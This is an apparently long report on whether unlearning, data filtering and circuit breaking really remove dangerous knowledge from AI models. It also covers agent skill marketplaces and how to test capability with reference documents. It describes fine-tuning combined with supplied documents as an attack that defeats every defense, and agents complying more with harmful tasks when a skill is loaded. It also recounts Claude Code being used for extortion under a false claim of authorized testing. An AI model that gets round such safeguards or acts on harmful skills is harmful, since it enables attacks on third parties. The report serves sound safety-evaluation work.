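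Unlearning changes the weights of a model that has already learned the material. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, write the usual objective as

L(w) = −λ_f L_f(w) + λ_r L_r(w)

Here w stands for the model's weights, L_f is its error on the material to forget, L_r is its error on the material to keep, and the two λ values set the balance between them. Lowering L makes the model worse at the material to forget while keeping it good at the material to keep. RMU, a widely used method, instead pushes the model's internal vectors for the unwanted topic towards a random direction.

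Unlearning costs far less than training a new model, but it often hides knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues note that fine-tuning consistently undoes existing unlearning safeguards within a few hundred steps. In theory, perfect unlearning would produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without the material, which is what perfect filtering of the training data produces from the start.

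### Rebuilding the tiger

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argued that even perfect removal fails once the knowledge is back in the context. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and X̂ the removed knowledge, a suitable prompt can give

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is also big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model, the model still knows about cats, size and stripes. A user can then write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could remove stripes too, but the model would then no longer understand zebras.

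Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, and their argument holds only if the model still knows the parts of the removed concept and can combine them when a prompt explains how. One sentence is enough to restore the concept of a tiger because so little is missing. If a developer removed a whole field, a user would have to supply much more and might not know what to include. Loading the removed documents avoids that problem if the model can follow them.

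A model can remember very little and still use what it reads. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymized text so that they would learn few facts. One with 3 billion parameters answered 3.8% of the questions on a test of factual recall, compared with 40.3% for the same kind of model trained normally. When models of this type answered from a supplied passage, the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 9.1 percentage points, versus 12.8 for an ordinary model.

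Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers also need to screen a model's inputs and outputs. They added that no unlearning method could outperform never training on the material. Later experiments contradict the second claim, because some methods that are worse at erasing knowledge also stop a model from using it when a user supplies it.

### The open-book test in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered data. To measure what the filter had removed, they used multiple-choice biology questions that experts consider a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

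Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. Their general knowledge showed no apparent damage.

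The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not improve their scores on the biology questions.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested what happened when the missing knowledge came from outside the model. They took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question for each. An expert was supposed to know the answer without the abstract, while a non-expert was supposed to find the question hard without it and trivial with it.

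The model saw only the question in the closed-book version and also saw the abstract in the open-book version. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. The abstract was one paragraph and covered a single question, but on that question it helped a filtered model more than fine-tuning on 300 million tokens did.

The open-book questions were deliberately easy, so the test measures reading and not the ability to plan a harmful project. Someone attempting such a project would also have to find the right papers, reconcile them when they disagree, adapt a method to the available equipment and notice when a step had gone wrong, none of which the test covers. Tests that let a model browse during a longer task, such as those OpenAI ran on its open-weight gpt-oss models, come closer to measuring these skills. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person could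 search for the same documents without a model.

Even so, the result shows that a developer who correctly says the filtered model doesn't know the material can't conclude that an agent built on that model is unable to answer questions about it. A search tool could supply the abstract.

These models were also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only to the level at which the unfiltered model scored 50% on the public version of the biology test, and did no formal instruction tuning. A stronger model with the same gaps in its knowledge would probably gain more from the same documents.

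### Circuit breaking and the combined attack

Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic. The developer adds small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, at several layers of the model. The developer trains them to leave the model's internal vectors unchanged on ordinary text, but to turn each vector at right angles to the original on text about the unwanted topic, so that the cosine similarity between the two is zero. The information is then no longer in the form that later layers were trained to use.

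Circuit breaking disrupts a model's use of information whether it comes from the weights or the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models failed to answer the biology questions even when the prompt included the abstract.

Circuit breaking is much easier to undo than filtering. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly made it ineffective. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also tested an attack that combined fine-tuning with the open-book questions, and it defeated all of their defenses.

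| Model | From memory | With the abstract | From memory, after fine-tuning | With the abstract, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Filtered | Poor | Good | Worse than the unfiltered model | Good |
| Filtered, with circuit breaking | Poor | Poor | Worse than the unfiltered model | Good |

The attack probably works because each half defeats one defense. Fine-tuning restores the model's ability to process the topic, and the abstract supplies the facts that filtering kept out, so the attacker doesn't have to teach the model the whole subject.

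Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or permission from the company that holds them. A company that offers a model only through its own website could refuse that permission, so filtering and circuit breaking together might protect against loaded documents in that case, although clever prompts would remain a risk. In one set of attacks with automatically generated prompts, circuit breaking did worse than filtering on average.

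Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can both fine-tune the model and give it documents. Testers who try these steps only separately would miss the combination, which was the only attack that beat every defense.

### Unlearning that also damages reading

Peng and colleagues treated the same effect as desirable. People who want a company to erase their personal records from a model may later paste those records into a prompt and ask for help. They need the model to be able to use the records in the prompt even after the information has been removed from the model itself.

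The main test uses profiles of fictitious authors, which could not have been in any model's original training data. The researchers started with models fine-tuned on these profiles, applied six unlearning methods to 5% of the material, and asked questions about that 5% with and without the relevant fact in the prompt.

All six methods made the models worse at using the supplied facts. On Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%. The table gives a language model's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three of the methods.

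| Model | Method | From memory | With the fact supplied | With the fact supplied, after Peng and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

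One prompt asked how an invented Kuwaiti author brings his home country into his French writing and included a sentence with the answer. After unlearning with RMU, the model replied with a string of repeated syllables. UNDIAL did less damage to the model's ability to use information in the prompt, probably because it trains the model towards new answers instead of only penalizing the old ones. UNDIAL also removed less of the original knowledge.

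The correction adds a third term to the objective:

L(w) = −λ_f L_f(w) + λ_r L_r(w) + λ_c C(w)

C measures how far the model's answers differ from the original model's when the fact is in the prompt. It is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Keeping C small trains the model to use the fact in the prompt as the original model does. Scores for answers from memory rose by only two or three percentage points on average.

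Peng and colleagues treat the loss of reading ability as a defect, which it is when the removed knowledge is personal records. A developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge would want RMU's low scores of 0.00 and 0.05, and would leave out the correction.

It is less clear whether the effect would hold against a determined user. The experiments removed a small set of invented facts from models with at most 8 billion parameters. On one question, RMU still blocked the answer when the researchers paraphrased the supplied fact or made the model infer it, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on exact wording. But the author's name stayed the same, and a harder test would describe the removed topic under a new name, much as a user might describe a tiger without calling it one. Anyone with the weights could also quickly undo RMU by fine-tuning the model.

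*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports that few-shot prompting, which places related questions and answers before a query, mostly failed to bring back unlearned knowledge. Scores often stayed near chance, although models treated with the ELM method generally improved with more examples. This is compatible with the open-book result. Related examples may help a model retrieve something it still holds, but they don't contain the missing fact, so few-shot prompting is a poor substitute for supplying the documents.

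### Newer ways of removing knowledge

Work since *Deep Ignorance* has made removal more precise and harder to reverse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training documents and kept the rest. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

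Filtering this thorough might also weaken a model's reading, so that it struggles with a medical abstract because it has rarely seen medical words. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could produce medical terms after seeing them in a question, though they almost always misused them. But those models were small and had no explanatory text to consult. The far larger models tested on CL-bench solved some tasks built on invented material when given the context. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a removed skill from a few examples found with a search tool, and recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

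Knowledge localization puts what the model learns about the unwanted subject in a part of the network that the developer can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other internal units for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights, which they set to zero after training.

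This method is less affected than filtering by documents that a classifier has missed. Once the reserved part has begun to specialize, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change that part most. Restoring the deleted knowledge by fine-tuning took 350 steps, the same as for a strict filter, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU. Shilov and colleagues did not test the method against supplied documents, but they expect it to have the same weakness as filtering.

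In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. They then fine-tuned models with about 1 billion parameters on medical text and measured how much each needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning text needed, in tokens |
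|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering, with unlearning during training | 2,090,000 |

The last method needed about 20 times as much text as filtering alone, but the amounts are small. The first is about the length of the Kalamang grammar book, and the last is only 0.01% of the model's training data. They are far below the 300 million tokens that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. The difference in measures probably explains part of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions.

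These three studies all measured resistance by fine-tuning, so the *Deep Ignorance* questions remain the main open-book evidence on filtered models. Glarou and Jaggi's method would be especially useful to test with documents supplied. Like RMU, it trains the model against the unwanted text rather than only withholding it, so it might damage the model's ability to read such text as well as recall it. Any such damage might also take longer to repair than RMU's.

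### A knowledge base for trusted users

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge but is good at using documents it is given could also be useful. Much of the biology that might help someone cause harm also helps people develop vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could store this dual-use knowledge in a knowledge base instead of the model's weights. The harness would search the knowledge base only for users the company trusts. A vaccine researcher would get answers based on the restricted papers, while an anonymous user would get the same model without them.

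The alternative is to give trusted users a model that has learned the material. Shilov and colleagues can produce both versions from one training run by keeping a copy of the model from before the deletion. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects. Its models have separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a company's private code. Each module can be switched on or off for each user, so the four modules give 16 combinations. Results for models of up to 5 billion parameters closely matched those of models trained on filtered data.

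A knowledge base is easier to manage. The company can correct or withdraw a document without retraining anything, and it can record which passages each user received. But the search may miss the right passage, and the CL-bench results suggest that models often fail to apply what they read. A module, by contrast, contains knowledge learned throughout training. When Roland and colleagues switched one on, performance on its subject returned to about the level of a model trained on all the data. The module is probably better for researchers who need the model to reason across a whole field.

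The knowledge base works only because filtered models can read what they have not learned, so an untrusted user who uploads the same papers may get much of the same help. The correction that Peng and colleagues developed, which lets a model forget a fact and still use it, would help trusted and untrusted users equally. The company therefore controls access to the documents, not the model's ability to use them. This protects unpublished material, but for published papers the company would also have to check what users upload and what the agent finds on the web. It could do neither with an open-weight model, because users can attach any collection they like.

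Circuit breaking might help a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues implemented it with adapters, which a company could in principle leave on for most users and switch off for trusted ones. Most users would then have a model that lacks the restricted knowledge and makes poor use of documents containing it, while trusted users would have one that can use those documents well. To check this, an evaluator would have to test the model with the adapters on and the restricted papers uploaded.

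## What public skill marketplaces offer, and to whom

A company can restrict its own knowledge base to users it trusts, but it can't restrict what other people publish. Anyone can search public skill marketplaces, and almost anyone can add to them. Some skills break AI companies' usage policies, and a few are designed to harm the people who install them. Others, published by experts doing legitimate work, may make a system more dangerous than either of those kinds does.

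### Publishing and installing a skill

In early 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). By contrast, OpenAI reviewed every ChatGPT plug-in before publication until it shut down the plug-in system in April 2024.

ClawHub stores its skills itself. Many other marketplaces are closer to search engines for GitHub, the site where programmers share code. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain that skill authors don't submit their skills to the marketplace skills.sh. When someone uses the site's command-line tool to install a skill from GitHub, the tool reports the installation and the site lists the skill.

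To install a skill, a user copies its folder to where the agent looks for skills, usually with a single command. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, point out that the user gives no approval beyond copying the folder. The skill adds no new privileges, but it can direct the agent to use those the agent already has. The researchers scanned 6,309 listings on ClawHub and another marketplace, SkillsMP, in the summer of 2026. Half showed evidence of being able to run shell commands, 31% of sending data over the network and 13% of accessing passwords or other credentials. The sample left out the most and least popular skills, so these shares may not hold for the marketplaces as a whole.

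Most published skills contain no scripts, so the marketplaces offer more know-how than ready-made programs. Holzbauer and colleagues found at least one script in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills, but in only 11.8% to 15.7% of skills from their other sources.

A skill can also change after someone has tested it, because some skills send the agent to a web page for further instructions, and whoever controls the page can rewrite it at any time. Li, Wu and colleagues cite a scan by the firm Air Security that found 17,822 such skills among 142,836, or about one in eight.

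### Why the counts differ

Researchers have published very different figures for the number of skills.

| Date | Coverage | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | SkillsMP and skills.rest, before filtering | 42,447 |
| December 2025 | The same, after filtering | 31,132 |
| January 2026 | SkillsMP alone | 73,193 |
| March 2026 | ClawHub and skills.rest | 98,440 |
| March 2026 | ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub, without duplicates | 238,180 |
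| November 2026 | ClawHub alone | 85,130 |
| November 2026 | SkillsMP alone, counted as files | Over 4 million |

The two December figures come from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the first large surveys of agent skills. The researchers removed 11,315 skills, including duplicates, skills in languages other than English and skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions. About two-thirds of those removed were listings whose GitHub repositories no longer existed. A marketplace that only links to GitHub can keep listing a skill long after its author has deleted it.

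Marketplaces also list many of the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded 296,389 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and about a fifth were copies of skills they already had from another source. They also found 91,583 skills on GitHub that they had not obtained from any of the three marketplaces. Removing a skill from every marketplace would therefore not make it unavailable.

The largest totals probably include many copies. Li and colleagues' snapshot for SkillsBench had about 2 million skills before they removed duplicates. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports four million for SkillsMP. That is a count of skill files, and popular files appear in many repositories. Anthropic's figure from October 2026 is far lower, at about a million published skills.

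The marketplaces have grown fast by any of these measures. SkillsMP went from 15,082 listings to 73,193 in about a month, although the first figure came from a crawl that relied on the site's search function and may have missed some listings. ClawHub had 18,412 skills on March 9, 2026, and more than four times as many by November.

### Harmful skills and malicious skills

A harmful skill is meant for a use that breaks usage policies, such as running a scam. The person who installs it is the attacker, and the victims are other people. A malicious skill attacks the person who installs it, for example by stealing passwords while disguised as an image converter.

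ClawHub's scanners search for signs of an attack on the user, such as hidden instructions or known malware. A well-made harmful skill needs neither and does what its description says. *HarmfulSkillBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) notes that these scans don't check whether a skill's stated purpose complies with AI companies' policies.

Harmful skills are more relevant to an inability argument than malicious ones, because they could help a user do something dangerous. Malicious skills mainly show how easily an unknown author can reach many agents.

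### Policy-breaking skills on two marketplaces

Jiang and colleagues collected 98,440 skills from ClawHub and skills.rest. They combined Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies into 21 categories. Fourteen cover prohibited uses, such as fraud and weapons development. The other seven cover fields such as medicine and law, where the policies allow AI assistance if a qualified person reviews the output and users know that AI was involved.

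GPT-5.4-Mini scored each skill's risk from 0 to 1 in each category, based on its name, description and section headings. The researchers averaged the scores from three runs and flagged any skill whose average exceeded 0.60 in at least one category. They flagged 4,858 skills, or 4.93% of the total: 2,355 on ClawHub (8.84% of its skills) and 2,503 on skills.rest (3.49%).

| Category | ClawHub | skills.rest | Total |
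|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 283 | 851 | 1,134 |
| Privacy violations | 615 | 347 | 962 |
| Fraud and scams | 619 | 307 | 926 |
| Financial advice without safeguards | 469 | 396 | 865 |
| Platform abuse, such as fake accounts | 507 | 225 | 732 |
| Weapons development | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The table shows seven of the categories, and a skill can fall into more than one. Cyberattack skills make up about 1% of the listings on each marketplace, so skills.rest has more of them mainly because it is larger. ClawHub's higher overall rate comes largely from privacy violations, fraud and platform abuse.

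About a third of the flagged skills are in the seven fields that require safeguards, and many of these would not worry someone testing for catastrophic risks. One such skill calculates intensive care patients' risk of death using a published scoring system. The researchers describe it as professionally written but count it as harmful because it doesn't require a clinician to review the result.

Weapons skills are even rarer than the table suggests. The researchers later assembled ten skills for each category to test agents' behavior, using published skills where they could. For weapons, they took only one from the marketplaces, a design for a low-cost rocket and launcher, and wrote the other nine themselves. Most of the 24 skills that the classifier had flagged as weapons skills were probably false alarms or too similar to one another to use. The researchers also used none of the 46 skills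 it had flagged for election interference.

### How many flagged skills are really harmful

To check the classifier, two people read 500 skills and judged whether each was harmful. Precision is the share of flagged skills that really are harmful, and at the 0.60 threshold it was 0.74. Applied to the whole set, that gives

0.74 × 4,858 ≈ 3,595

harmful skills, or 3.7% of the collection instead of 4.93%.

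This is only a rough correction. The researchers chose the 500 skills by taking 50 from each of ten equal score bands between 0.50 and 1.00, but the flagged skills may not be spread so evenly. The precision at different thresholds implies that about half of the sampled skills scoring between 0.60 and 0.70 were harmful, compared with 89% of those above 0.90. The number of harmful skills could therefore range from about 2,400, if nearly all the flagged skills scored just above the threshold, to about 4,300, if nearly all scored above 0.90.

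The check also can't show how many harmful skills the classifier missed. The reported recall of 0.92 means it caught 92% of the harmful skills in the labeled sample, but every skill in that sample scored at least 0.50. Nobody checked the much larger group that scored lower. If 1% of the 93,582 unflagged skills were harmful, the total would rise by more than 900. Some misses are likely, since the classifier wasn't given the full instructions and an author can give a harmful skill a bland description.

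These uncertainties matter less for a safety case than for marketplace moderation. Even if half of the 1,134 cyberattack skills were wrongly flagged, an attacker would still have hundreds to choose from. The count does not show whether any of them would improve on what a model can already do.

Flagged skills on ClawHub had a median of 261 downloads, compared with 229 for other skills. Only 2.2% of flagged skills had no downloads, compared with 12.6% of the others. But authors can inflate download counts, and a download doesn't show what anyone did with the skill.

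### Whether agents go along with harmful skills

Jiang and colleagues then tested six models, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, on 200 harmful skills, 62 of which they had written themselves. GPT-5.4-Mini scored the answers, giving 0 for a refusal or harmless answer and 1 for a fully harmful answer without safeguards. Its scores correlated closely with human ratings on a sample of 99 answers.

The average score was 0.27 when the models received harmful tasks without a skill, and 0.47 when they received the same tasks with the relevant skill in the context. It rose to 0.76 when the models had the skill but the user stated no harmful task.

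The comparison between 0.27 and 0.47 is cleaner because only the skill changed. The third condition used a different request, so the rise to 0.76 partly reflects what the user asked for. A model may also be more likely to explain a document it has been given than to help with a crime the user has declared.

The test measures willingness rather than ability, because the researchers removed all scripts from the skills and judged written plans without having agents carry them out. A detailed plan can earn a high score even if it would fail or only repeats what the skill says. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they couldn't, so the same models might behave differently in ordinary use.

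A developer still can't assume that a model will refuse as often with a skill loaded as without one. This matters for a safety case that relies on refusals, but has little bearing on one that argues the model is unable to cause harm.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The best-known malicious skills appeared on ClawHub in early 2026. Koi Security disclosed the campaign, known as ClawHavoc, on February 1. By February 5, according to Li, Wu and colleagues, the Chinese security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their own skills' download counts. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* describes packages disguised as legitimate functions. Once installed, they stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

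*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites another count, from Cisco, of more than 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. At that share, ClawHub would have held only about 4,000 skills, so the 20% figure can't be applied to today's much larger collection. In a separate study of 98,380 skills from public marketplaces, researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, but Yang and colleagues agreed with that label for only 95 of them.

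A marketplace can do little once a skill has spread. In a later campaign, during July 2026, a malicious skill on skills.sh reached more than 1.7 million installations. The sites hosting it removed it within twelve hours of being told, but copies remained in other repositories and on users' computers. Li, Wu and colleagues explain that the skills format has no way to withdraw copies that are already installed. If a skill turned out to give agents a dangerous capability, its installed copies could not be withdrawn either.

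### Attackers who supplied their own instructions

Attackers don't have to find a suitable skill on a marketplace. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort money, potentially affecting at least 17 organizations in a month. The victims included hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

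The criminal had written an instruction file, CLAUDE.md, containing preferred attack methods, guidance on prioritizing targets, and a claim that the work was authorized security testing. The file could therefore have affected both what the agent was able to do and what it was willing to do.

Anthropic plays down the first effect, calling the file "simply a preferential guide" and saying that Claude Code still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take and how to word the demands. If that is right, most of the capability was already in the model and its tools, and the file mainly made the agent's work consistent and gave it a cover story. But Anthropic reports no comparison with the file removed, and a company that sees only the misuse can't easily make one, so the case shows that criminals use instruction files but not how much they gain from them.

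Plug-ins have played a similar part. Liu and colleagues cite the espionage campaign GTG-1002, in which state-sponsored attackers connected Claude Code to MCP servers built for the purpose. The agent carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own, including scanning networks and collecting passwords. The attackers supplied tools as well as advice, so testing the model without those tools would have left out part of the system that carried out the attack.

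### Expert skills with a second use

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that attackers experimented with a public skill plug-in for Claude Code that somebody else had written. The plug-in contains a condensed knowledge base of more than 85,000 real software vulnerabilities, which the Chinese platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. WooYun ran a bug bounty program, in which researchers report flaws so that companies can fix them.

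The same material can help a company find flaws in its own software or an attacker find them in someone else's. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the examples lead the model to analyze code more like an experienced specialist and notice logical errors it might otherwise not prioritize. This resembles the flood-risk task, where the skill may only have directed the models to a method they already knew. Google doesn't give success rates with and without the skill, or say whether the attackers found anything with it.

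Security tools have the same double use. Google also found a suspected China-linked group using Strix, an agent framework for penetration testing, against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity platform. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Their tools have to work on real systems, so they are also useful to someone without permission.

Automated checks have trouble telling the two uses apart. In a sample of 1,218 skills, Liu and colleagues' scanner flagged 67.4% of the security skills, the highest rate of any category. They caution that this figure includes both real problems and functions that a security tool is supposed to have. A marketplace that removed everything its scanner flagged would lose much of what defenders use.

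Expert skills may add more capability than openly harmful ones. Their authors often know the subject well and can test the instructions in their own work without hiding it. The skills break no policy, so marketplaces have little reason to remove them, and a model is less likely to refuse a request that looks like routine professional work. Many openly harmful skills, by contrast, automate tasks that require little expertise, such as collecting personal data or running fake accounts.

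A legitimate skill is unlikely to include the steps that matter only for causing harm, and an attacker who doesn't understand the field may be unable to fill them in or notice a mistake. Legitimate skills probably leave out the least in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers look for the same flaws.

The gap is probably larger in biology. A skill that helps plan experiments or work out why one failed could be useful to vaccine researchers and also to someone working with a dangerous pathogen. Either would still need materials, equipment and practical experience. But in SkillsBench, skills helped most in natural science, so good skill files for laboratory work could help substantially with the parts that an agent can do.

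The marketplace surveys don't show how many laboratory biology skills exist, because neither the categories that Liu and colleagues used nor those in HarmfulSkillBench cover the field. A skill for ordinary laboratory work would probably not count as weapons development, so the 24 flagged weapons skills are a poor guide to how much public material could help with a biological weapon. Evaluators would learn more by asking biologists to pick the most useful laboratory skills and then testing the model with those loaded.

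## Testing dangerous capabilities with reference material supplied

O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test gave the model one paragraph of reference material per question. A safety case needs a harder test, in which the model attempts a long task with the sort of library a real user might put together.

### Building the test

The evaluator starts with a threat and a particular kind of user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes two biological threats. In one, a model helps someone with an undergraduate science degree produce a known weapon. In the other, it replaces one of the few leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

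A graduate working alone can get textbooks, open-access papers and anything on a public skill marketplace. A well-funded team can also pay a consultant to write a skill for its exact purpose. The evaluator should choose material that the type of user being considered could obtain, and record the date, since better material may appear later.

The reference material must not contain the answers to the test, or the model could copy them. One solution is to write questions whose answers nobody has published. For a test in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists with PhDs wrote out laboratory protocols they had used, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They then introduced errors for the model to find.

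Another solution is to block websites that contain the answers, but this can also remove material that a real user would have. OpenAI blocked protocols.io, a site for sharing laboratory methods, during a test based on published protocols. That was reasonable for measuring whether models could find errors themselves, but a real user could have looked up the protocol. Evaluators should remove the answers to test questions while keeping as much as possible of the knowledge needed to work them out.

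The evaluator then runs the same tasks with different material. Each version of the test is called an arm.

| Arm | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | – | – |
| Irrelevant text, as long as the documents | Nothing added | The effect of a long context |
| Relevant documents | Irrelevant text | The information in the documents |
| Expert-written skill | Relevant documents | The expert's selection, ordering and unpublished know-how |
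| Relevant documents plus tools | Relevant documents | What tools add once the model has the documents |

All arms need the same model, harness, number of attempts, and time and token limits. They should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, so that the scores reflect ability rather than willingness.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model can troubleshoot a delicate biological process, and uses cheesemaking as a harmless stand-in. The model reads a dairy's records of 100 failed batches and has to name the cause of each failure. The scores in this example are invented.

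| Arm | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 12 |
| A history of railways, 40,000 tokens | 10 |
| Chapters from dairy textbooks, 40,000 tokens | 31 |
| A cheesemaker's skill, 4,000 tokens | 52 |
| The textbook chapters and a program that models acidity | 45 |

The railway history slightly lowered the score, so the content of the textbooks is worth 21 points rather than 19. Because the arms share the same batches, the evaluator can also compare them batch by batch. Say the model diagnosed b = 24 batches only with the textbooks and c = 3 only with the railway history. With n = 100 batches, the gain d and its standard error are

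d = (b − c) / n = 0.21

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(27 − 4.41) / 100 ≈ 0.048

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 30 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The cheesemaker's skill added another 21 points with a tenth as much text. This could reflect knowledge that isn't in the textbooks, or just a good choice of what to include. To find out which, the evaluator could have a model condense the same chapters into a skill of 4,000 tokens. A score near 50 would suggest that the textbooks already contained most of what mattered. A score near 31 would suggest that the gain came from the cheesemaker's own knowledge, unless the model had condensed the chapters badly.

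Adding the acidity program to the textbooks raised the score by 14 points. If it raised the skill's score by the same amount, the skill and program together would score 66, but only another run could confirm this. The result might be higher if the skill explained how to interpret the program's output, or lower if the skill and program helped with the same batches. A determined user would use both, so a test meant to support an inability argument should include that combination.

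If the evaluator had decided in advance that 40 correct diagnoses would be a cause for concern, the model would have stayed below that threshold with nothing added and with the textbooks alone. It would have reached the threshold with the skill, or with the textbooks and the program. An evaluator who stopped after adding the textbooks would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model was no cause for concern.

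### Hacking with and without a description

A short document can greatly improve an agent's ability to hack. In an early study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 security flaws that were public but that some system owners might not yet have fixed. The agent had a browser, web search, a command line and a way to run code. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when it could read their published descriptions, and one (7%) when it could not.

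The 87% counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time.

With only 15 flaws, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 60% to 98% with the descriptions and 0.2% to 32% without them. They don't overlap, so the descriptions clearly helped on these flaws. But Fang and colleagues tested only flaws they could reproduce in open-source software, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for software in general.

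Withholding the description also added a step to the task, because the agent had to find the flaw before exploiting it. GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five, so finding the flaw was not the only difficulty. An extra test condition that named only the type of flaw would have helped to separate the two steps.

The weaker models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, exploited none of the flaws even with the descriptions, apparently because they were much worse at using tools. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that the same group's earlier agents, which broke into test websites, did far worse without documents or detailed prompts.

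Agents now need much less help of this kind. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which teams of agents exploited unpublished flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The 7% result was for GPT-4 in early 2024, and it is far too low to treat as a limit on what current agents can do without descriptions of the flaws.

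### Browsing in the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as an open-weight model, so it could not control what users would later add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before its release. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then trained it on biology tasks while it used a web browser. In a test like this, the web acts as a huge knowledge base that the model searches itself.

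The gpt-oss models could browse during the biology tests, as could OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, generally could not, and they had no extra biology training. However, tests with the non-profit SecureBio included DeepSeek R1 both with and without browsing.

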